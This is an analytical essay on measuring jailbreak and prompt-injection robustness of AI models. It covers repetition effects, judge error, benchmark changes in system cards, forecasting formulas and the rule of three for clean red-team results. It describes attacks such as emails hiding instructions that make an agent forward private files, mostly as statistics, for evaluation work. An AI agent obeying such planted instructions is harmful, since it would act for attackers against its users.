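*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises this analysis for not measuring how much weaker the evidence becomes when the conditions fail. The criticism is fair in general, but some of the individual effects, such as the effect of repetition, are easy to measure.

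### Asking again without a jailbreak

Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, and also sent each request once without a jailbreak as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best jailbreak on 88%, so the jailbreak looks very effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to the same model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. Most of the 57-point gap between the baseline and the best jailbreak could therefore come from asking more often. Many of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on Llama 2, so they may have been worse than repeating the request.

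The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. They also set the temperature to 2.0, which is unusually high and tends to make text less coherent. Some of the requests were also harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided two of these problems by using a more ordinary temperature of 0.8 and 50 requests that were more plainly harmful. When they sent each request to Llama 2 7B once, none of their three judges found any successes. When they sent each one 100 times, the judge with the most detailed criteria found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Repetition alone therefore had a large effect at an ordinary temperature too, though smaller than the 83% suggests.

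In the same study, none of the eight jailbreaks scored above 30% on Llama 2 with that judge. Concluding that plain repetition beats them all would be Huang and colleagues' mistake in reverse, because repetition produced 100 responses per request and the jailbreaks produced between one and 25.

Before claiming that a jailbreak works, evaluators should compare it with the plain request, using the same number of responses and the same settings. For a jailbreak that gets five responses, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request five times as well as once. Comparing the jailbreak with the five-response baseline shows how much the jailbreak adds, and the difference between the two baselines shows how much repetition adds.

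A jailbreak that does no better over 50 attempts than simply repeating the request could still be dangerous if it usually works on the first attempt. An attacker whose account might be banned after a few suspicious requests would much prefer it to repetition. These experiments used Llama 2, a 2023 model, so they don't show how well plain repetition works on current models.

### A lead that reversed

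Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment tested the eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests throughout. They then changed the number of attempts for two of the methods, called DeepInception and rewriting, on the model Vicuna-7B:

| Arrangement | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

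Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The number of responses may not be the only cause, because the revised version also had one starting point instead of five. Still, the number of searches could explain most of the fall in its success rate. If one search succeeds 16% of the time on every request, five independent searches would succeed about 58% of the time (1 − 0.84^5), close to the original 64%.

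Small samples make many such comparisons unreliable. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%, and some studies use as few as 40 requests. The gaps here are too large to be explained by the choice of 50 requests, but Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment, and the exact figures could change if it were repeated.

Even when two jailbreaks get the same number of attempts, which one is more successful can depend on that number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One had the higher success rate with a single attempt, but the other had the higher rate with 15. The ranking depends on how success rates vary across tasks as well as on their average, as it does when comparing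 base models with their RL versions.

Feng and colleagues use that variation to predict success rates for numbers of attempts that would be too expensive to test. They make n attempts at each request and estimate a number α, which is lower when more requests have success rates close to zero. The predicted rate for a larger number N is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4, ASR@1000 should be about 84%. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Researchers could therefore publish a curve for each jailbreak without making all 1,000 attempts, and readers could see where the ranking changes. However, any mistakes the judge makes will carry over into the predictions.

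### Different judges, different rankings

The 50% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues found for repeated plain requests was based on judgments by Qwen3-30B, a language model that checked whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was. A smaller classifier gave a rate of 80%, and keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%. Some of the responses that keyword matching counted as successes were useless, incoherent text containing words from the request.

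The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the jailbreaks. One method ranked first of the eight under keyword matching, with a 96% success rate across the three models, but last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this method and found that 31 only restated the request.

Model rankings can change in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which Claude Haiku had an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Sonnet appeared safer instead of Haiku.

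Using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may make different mistakes on different models. For single attempts, the expected ASR is

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α))

where α now stands for the true success rate. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If its true- and false-positive rates are 90% and 30% on one model and 76% and 16% on the other, it will report 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

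### How judge errors build up

False positives become much more important when one success among many attempts is enough. If a judge's errors are independent, they build up by the same formula as real successes. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a model that never gives a harmful response will appear to fail on 64% of requests after 50 attempts at each:

| Judge's false-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
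|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| 3.9% | 4% | 33% | 86% | Nearly 100% |

Even a 2% false-positive rate may be optimistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on the two sets. A judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to keep the apparent jailbreak success rate against a perfectly safe model below 5% over 50 attempts.

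The table shows what happens if every request is equally likely to cause an error. In practice, a judge may be wrong repeatedly about a few requests and almost never about the rest. If it wrongly accepts half of the responses to 4% of requests and makes no other mistakes, its average false-positive rate is still 2%, but the apparent success rate stays at or below 4% however many attempts are counted.

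A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of response. In Maple and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, the HarmBench classifier, used as the judge, flagged none of the 1,500 responses at 15 of the 36 settings, so its false-positive rate on those responses was zero. In Mu's tests, the same classifier agreed with people about 88% of the time on a mixture of refusals and other responses.

The HarmBench judge did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), where people labelled 6,642 responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a sample of these with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, HarmBench was right only 45% of the time for plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Judges in general did little better than chance. This sample is harder than Mu's because it leaves out the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean judges are close to guessing on all responses.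 But these borderline responses decide the ASR when any flagged response counts as a success.

In one of the paper's comparisons, the jailbreak with the highest reported success rate fell to last place after a correction for false positives. It used up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many more chances to produce a false positive.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, though someone still has to read them. If 30% of flagged responses are harmful, a single one has a 70% chance of being a false alarm, while five independent ones have an 83% chance of including at least one harmful one. However, this assumes that the 30% rate applies to every request. If the model never gives a harmful answer to a particular request, every flagged response to it is a false alarm, however many the tester collects.

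### When one example is enough

Much red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, aims to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. *EvalSafetyGap* contrasts benchmarks, which sample from a stated set of cases, with open-ended red-teaming, which looks for failures and changes its tests as it finds them. If a team finds one serious failure in 10,000 attempts, the developer has something to fix, and it would be a mistake to reject the finding because another team made only 100 attempts.

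Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They call such findings a kind of "existence proof" and aim their criticism at people who use success rates to compare models or methods. Their conditions therefore don't apply to a team that reports a failure and claims only that it can happen. The team still needs to check that the failure is real, because a long search with an automated judge will produce false alarms.

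The same conditions apply when the developer claims to have fixed the problem. If the team made 10,000 attempts before the fix and 1,000 after it, it might find fewer failures the second time simply because it made fewer attempts.

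## Prompt-injection rates as attackers get more attempts

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, meant to make the agent act for an attacker. For example, an agent summarising someone's inbox might read an email containing an instruction to forward private files. The attacker can plant many such messages. Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, but the company has changed its tests so often that few figures can be compared across cards.

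### Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The Anthropic card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Thousands of people had competed to attack AI agents in an online arena, and Gray Swan kept a set of attacks that worked on several models. It then measured the chance of at least one success in 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results, which the last column compares with what independent, equally hard attacks would produce:

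| Attempts | Measured success rate | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap is small at ten attempts and very large at 100 because some of the attacker's goals are much harder to achieve than others. In a simple model that reproduces all three measurements, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest. The average single-attempt success rate is then 4.7%, and the attacker achieves 34% of the goals within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Real goals must vary in difficulty more than they do in this model.

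The 63% probably covers more than hidden instructions. The card has one chart for those alone and another that adds jailbreaks and direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. In February 2026, the Anthropic card for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped the direct attacks and corrected errors in the benchmark's grading. On that version, attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 16.5% after 100 attempts. Comparing the 63% with a figure from a later card would show a large improvement that came mostly from the change in the test.

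Opus 4.6's prompt-injection rate after 100 attempts was 14.8%, or 21.7% with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. The increase surprised Anthropic because extended thinking had made earlier models more resistant, and Anthropic found no similar increase in its other tests. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the difference amounts to little more than one scenario.

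### Desktop agents and coding agents

Attacks from a fixed collection may miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. These are the results for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking:

| Setting | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% |
| Desktop, original attacker | 0% | 0% |
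| Desktop, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Desktop, stronger attacker, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The first and third rows come from different attacks, though VentureBeat presented them as the same attack moved from a coding environment to a desktop and concluded that the model is strongest where its environment is narrow. Opus 4.5 had already reached 0% on the desktop test with extended thinking, so Anthropic and Gray Swan built a stronger attacker for that test. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 was as safe on the desktop as in coding.

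Changing the attacker made more difference than allowing 200 attempts. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, the attack success rate after 200 attempts rose from 0% to 78.6% with the stronger attacker. The perfect coding score also did not hold for the later Opus 4.8, which Shade broke in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with extended thinking and 38 without it, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June. By then Anthropic had trained the attacker against newer models, including Sonnet 4.6, which probably explains much of the change.

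The desktop test has 14 scenarios, so 78.6% is 11 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 95%. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts would have broken all 14, so the three unbroken scenarios must have been much harder than average.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, is a more extreme case. According to the Anthropic card, 15 of 2,800 desktop attack attempts (0.54%) succeeded with extended thinking. All 15 were in one of the 14 scenarios, which had a success rate of 7.5%, and no attempt succeeded in the other 13. If the success rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about two-thirds of them.

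The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on its safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so the safeguards probably didn't make the model less safe. But a company that published only one measure could choose whether its safeguards appeared to help or hurt.

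### A hundred attempts and a single-attempt rate

Some figures that look like success rates after many attempts are averages over single attempts. In Anthropic's article on browser defences, an attacker gets 100 attempts in each web environment, and Opus 4.5 has an attack success rate of 1.4% with the newest safeguards. Anthropic divided the number of successes by the number of attacks the model encountered, so 1.4% is the average success rate per attack, not the chance of a break-in over 100 attempts. If every environment were equally vulnerable, an attacker would have a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true figure is probably much lower because environments differ, but readers can't calculate it from the published average.

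The Opus 4.6 card fixed this by reporting success rates both per attempt and per scenario, but it also cut the attempts from 100 to 10 per environment. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, the attacker succeeded on 6.4% of attempts against Opus 4.5 and at least once in 18.8% of scenarios. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.29% and 2.06%.

This cut is defensible because Anthropic spread a similar number of runs across many more scenarios. The new test made 3,890 attempts across 389 scenarios, while the earlier chart had between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each bar. The new test therefore gives a better estimate of the average across websites, but less information about an attacker who keeps trying on one of them.

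Competitions for human attackers need another way of counting, such as the share of submitted attacks that succeed. Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest to test Sonnet 5, with 11 scenarios and prizes for successful attacks. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and each could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. Of the attacks submitted against Sonnet 5, 0.19% succeeded, compared with 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

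That rule makes the success rate hard to interpret, because the people who fail most contribute most of the attempts. Suppose one contestant succeeds on the second try and moves on, while nine others fail 100 times each. The success rate is one in 902, or 0.11%, even though one contestant in ten succeeded. So 0.19% is not the chance that a skilled attacker succeeds. The contest is still good evidence that Sonnet 5 was harder to attack than GPT-5.5, because the same rule applied to both.

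### From 100 attempts to 15

By mid-2026, Claude models were doing so well on ART that Anthropic replaced it. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, lists a 4.8% attack success rate for Claude Mythos Preview after 100 attempts. With 19 scenarios, that is equivalent to less than one failed scenario, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The paper's authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. Anthropic tested models with 1,130 attacks that had worked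 well across several of the models in the competition. It reports the chance of success after 1, 10 and 15 attempts, and these are some of the figures in the Opus 5 card:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, with a prompt-injection rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was 43.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic's models, which had no extra safeguards, while the others may have had some. It is also unfair to models that were in the original competition, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, because contestants had developed attacks directly against them.

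Replacing ART was reasonable because the new scenarios are more realistic and include coding and desktop work, whereas ART covered only the use of software tools. Anthropic also handled the change well at first by reporting both benchmarks in the Sonnet 5 card, which let readers see that Sonnet 5 was close to Opus 4.8 on each. But only Claude models had little room left to improve on ART. The notes that list Mythos Preview at 4.8% also list a Gemini model at 75.6%, so ART could still distinguish between companies' models.

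Anthropic's case for the lower cutoff is weaker. It wrote that the new benchmark gives "more signal at lower attempt counts", and the table supports this, since the models are already far apart after 15 attempts. That is a good reason to publish the result for 15 attempts, but it doesn't justify leaving out the result for 100. The number of runs can't have been the main obstacle, because 100 attempts in each of 28 scenarios is 2,800 runs, exactly the size of the desktop test for Opus 5. The supply of attacks may be a more practical obstacle, since there are only about 40 per scenario and a test with 100 attempts would have to repeat some of them.

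The change removed a comparison of different companies' models under persistent attack. Anthropic still allows 200 attempts in its coding and desktop tests, but the tables for those tests list only Claude models. The shared benchmark no longer shows whether a rival's 20% rate after 15 attempts would level off or keep climbing with more attempts.

The number of attempts counted also affects how large Anthropic's lead looks. Attackers' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 times as high as against Opus 5 after one attempt and ten times as high after 15, while the gap grows from 3 to 18 percentage points. The ratio would probably shrink further with more attempts, since no rate can exceed 100%.

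The card does not connect the number 15 to any particular attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on their target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely, which supports counting few attempts for an attack on one company. It also notes that a single malicious web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Every visiting agent is then another attempt, with no further work by the attacker. The single-attempt rate is the right figure for estimating that kind of damage. If 100,000 agents read such pages and the rate is 0.2%, about 200 will be compromised.

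### Other developers and the US government

Few other companies publish comparable figures. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the cards for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI gave scores on prompt-injection benchmarks but did not separate coding from desktop use or show how the rates rise with repeated attempts. Google reported that Gemini 3 was more resistant than its earlier models but gave no success rates. Anthropic's figures, such as 78.6%, therefore look alarming partly because a company that reports only one attempt, or no rate at all, has no comparable figure to attract headlines.

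Journalists sometimes fill the gap with figures that aren't comparable. In a separate article comparing the two companies' testing, VentureBeat cited both Anthropic's rates after 200 attempts and single-attempt rates of 5% and 6% for OpenAI's o1. It labeled the o1 figures as single-attempt, but they concern harmful text and malicious code, so they differ from Anthropic's in the kind of attack as well as the number of attempts.

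VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.6 also presents tests of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo as evidence that persistence helps attackers. Jailbreaks in those tests succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in longer conversations. But an attacker in a longer conversation can build on earlier replies, which isn't possible with repeated independent attempts, so the two effects need separate measurements.

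*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. In a separate analysis, new attacks written for that model raised the success rate to 81%, from 11% for the best existing attack.

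About a fifth of the cases resisted all 25 attempts, whereas a 57% success rate would have reached 99% within six if all cases were equally hard to attack. The new attacks raised the success rate by 70 percentage points and repetition raised it by 23, though the two results come from different sets of cases. In Anthropic's desktop tests, too, a better attacker made more difference than extra tries with the old one.

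### The cards of autumn 2026

Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. In September, Anthropic changed its prompt-injection testing to include this handover in the results in the Fable 5.1 card, because users will encounter it too.

The measured success rate is now a mixture of two models' rates. If the older model handles a share f of the attempts, the overall rate is

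(1 − f) × p_new + f × p_old

Suppose the new model fails 0.1% of the time, the old one fails 7% of the time, and the old one handles 5% of attempts. The overall rate is about 0.45%, and nearly four-fifths of the successful attacks are against the old model. Similarly, in the real tests, every successful attack in the coding test and 21 of the 29 in the browser test got through to a fallback model. Testing the whole product is the right way to tell users how safe they are, but the result is a poor measure of the new model's progress, and a comparison with Opus 5's figures would mix the new model's performance with the fallback model's.

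Three weeks later, the summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so good results on these tests do not show that it resists every kind of manipulation.

### Forecasting with a power law

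Testing 10,000 attempts per goal is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results from fewer. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each harmful request. At least one version succeeded for 89% of the requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

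−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are fitted to the results. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. A tester can therefore plot −log(ASR) against N on logarithmic scales for small N, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to larger N.

The three figures for Opus 4.5 show how well this works on a different kind of test. With natural logarithms, −log(ASR) is 3.06 after one attempt, 1.09 after ten and 0.46 after 100. The first tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by 0.36 and the second by 0.42, so the line bends. Extrapolating from the first two results gives 68% after 100 attempts, which is reasonably close to the actual 63% and far better than the 99% from assuming equal difficulty.

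Extrapolating to more attempts is riskier, because very different assumptions fit the same three data points. This table compares a power law drawn through the last two points with two simple models. In the first model, described above, attacks never succeed on 37% of goals. In the second, attacks succeed 7.8% of the time on 60% of goals and 0.08% of the time on the rest.

| Attempts | Measured | Power law | 37% of goals never fall | 40% of goals fall rarely |
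|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.6% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | – | 82% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | – | 92% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

The models differ on the hardest goals, where 100 attempts would usually all fail whether the success rate is 0.08% or zero. Drawing the curve differently can't resolve this without more attempts or other information about those goals.

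There are also mathematical reasons to treat a power law as only an approximation over a limited range. It arises when the goals' per-attempt success rates are spread smoothly down towards zero, but a benchmark has a fixed number of goals. Once only the hardest achievable goal is left, the chance that no attack has achieved it falls exponentially with more attempts, which is faster than any power law. If some goals are impossible, the overall success rate levels off below 100% instead. And if the judge occasionally counts a failed attack as a success, the measured rate can keep rising after the real one has stopped.

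### Forecasting from the spread of success rates

Another approach is to estimate how success rates vary between goals and calculate the curve from that. Schaeffer and colleagues had traced the power law to a small share of very hard tasks. They found that this approach could estimate the power law's exponent as accurately as fitting the curve, with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

The formula that Feng and colleagues published in January 2026 for predicting jailbreak success rates comes from this approach. It assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at a success rate p is proportional to

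p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The formula then follows in three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes. Under the assumption, these counts follow a known pattern, the beta-binomial distribution, so the tester can find the α and β that fit them best.
2. Calculate the expected share of requests that survive N attempts, which is the average of (1 − p)^N over the beta distribution. For large N, this is approximately a constant times N^(−α).
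3. Divide the share surviving N attempts by the share surviving n. The constant cancels, leaving (n/N)^α.

Multiplying the measured share of survivors by (n/N)^α gives the forecast. Starting from the measured result limits the error from a poor estimate of α. For instance, if ASR@100 is 60%, changing α from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the predicted ASR@1000 only from 84% to 80%. This helps explain why the forecasts from 100 to 1,000 attempts were so accurate.

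This method and the power law are closely related. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the share of requests that survive, so in both formulas that share declines as a power of N. They differ when the success rate is low. A beta distribution fitted to Opus 4.5's rates after one and ten attempts predicts about 85% after 100, which is much worse than the power law's 68%. This test is harsh, because Feng and colleagues use the counts for every request and many more attempts. But it does expose a limitation of the beta distribution, which spreads success rates smoothly and has no separate group of goals that attacks never achieve. It will therefore predict too high a success rate for a model that has such a group.

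### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer may also want to know what will happen when millions of people send different prompts, most of them untested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt leads the model to respond with some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

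Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The theory predicts that the top end of many distributions has a similar shape, so the highest values in a sample can be used to estimate still higher values outside it. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them. The points fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line to a share of one in a million gives the score to expect from the worst of a million prompts.

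Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the tenth worst has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. With natural logarithms, −log p is 9.2 for the worst and 13.8 for the tenth worst, so a prompt that is ten times rarer has a value two-thirds as large. Continuing at that rate gives this forecast:

| Number of prompts | Expected success probability of the worst one |
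|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Most testers who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would see no successes, but the forecast is that at least one in a million users would have a prompt that works about one time in 15. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could be useful for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Their method needs probabilities too small to measure by counting successes. Developers can get these more easily than outsiders because they can read them from the model's own token probabilities.

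### What a forecast can say about Opus 5

These methods are well suited to estimating the missing result for Opus 5 after 100 attempts. If the success rate on each scenario stays fixed, we can bound that result without assuming a particular distribution of success rates. Each extra attempt can add no more than the one before it, because attacks succeed on the easiest scenarios first. Between the first attempt and the fifteenth, the rate rose by about 0.13 points per attempt. Another 85 attempts could therefore add at most 11 points, so the rate after 100 must lie between 2% and about 13%.

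A beta distribution fitted to the two published figures gives a forecast of about 5%. That forecast is sensitive to rounding, because the single-attempt rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, which would put the forecast anywhere from about 4% to 9%. Very resistant models are generally the hardest to forecast, because a test with only a handful of successes provides little evidence of how those successes are spread.

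These forecasts all assume that the attacker keeps using the same method. Shade's original version had no successes in 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5 on the desktop, so any curve fitted to those results would have stayed close to zero. The stronger version then succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios.

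## Red-team tests that stop early or find nothing

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a file of secrets, told it never to reveal them, and invited the public to trick it by email. The assistant, named Fiu, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, and nobody had extracted the secrets.

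Forecasts like those for Opus 5 start from a few observed successes, and here there were none. A run of failures still puts an upper limit on the success rate, p. The limit is the value of p at which N independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

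p ≈ 3/N

By the statistical rule of three, if none of 6,000 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the true rate were higher, a run of 6,000 attempts would include at least one success more than 95% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, which they weren't. In the first three days, Fiu received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, or about 55 an hour (Irarrázaval, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). It checked its inbox hourly at first and later every three hours, according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026). It therefore probably read dozens of attacks together, and the crude ones could alert it to the subtle ones. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also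 began skipping emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

An assistant in ordinary use would get one malicious email among normal ones, without that warning. The emails that arrived before Fiu wrote its note are the closest match, but 500 failures can only establish an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate. Many attempts were also near-copies of each other, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each of the 2,000 people as one trial gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the share of such people who would succeed.

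The set-up also made attacks harder. Fiu did not reply to failed attacks, so senders could not learn from them, and the rules barred automated mass sending. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with Fiu would be more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once. The stronger automated attacker in Anthropic's desktop tests broke the same model. Willison still advises against using such a system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

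### What a clean result can support

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a product that answers millions of requests could still do a lot of harm.

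The calculation can also start from the true rate. A model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 prompts will pass all 520 with probability 0.999^520, or 59%. These are the chances of a clean result for other rates and test sizes:

| True rate of harmful responses | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
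| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Benchmarks of this size can rule out common failures but provide almost no evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 prompts.

A developer often wants to claim more than an upper limit, for example that its new model is safer than the last one. Kaur calculates how many clean responses each claim needs:

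| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated limit | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
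| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The rows about odds compare a model that has the stated rate with one that has half of it. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the more dangerous model by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and a rate of one in 1,000, this comes to 0.77. Someone who thought the two models equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the more dangerous one at 44%, only slightly below the original 50%.

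Kaur also points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a 1% failure rate for the more dangerous model, it is 1.4 times as strong. The more dangerous model would fail about five times on average and the safer one between two and three times, so even a single failure favours the safer model. A clean benchmark, however large, doesn't cancel out a serious failure that a red team has reproduced, because that failure proves the model can do the harmful thing.

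These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble real users' requests. Real attacks might be closer to the benchmark prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare. The limits also cover only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the limit for AdvBench roughly doubles, to 1.1%.

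### What counts as one trial

The rule of three applies to independent trials, which are easy to overcount. Suppose an expert sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, and never gets a harmful answer. Kaur counts this as one trial. The messages all come from one person's ideas, and if the underlying idea doesn't work, neither will its variations. Counting them as a hundred trials would put the upper limit on the success rate at 3%. With one trial the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. A second trial would require repeating the whole campaign with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

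One campaign can still be good evidence if it is much more likely to break dangerous models than acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it does not break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far between a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a model that fails on one in 2,000. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5 when it does not break the model.

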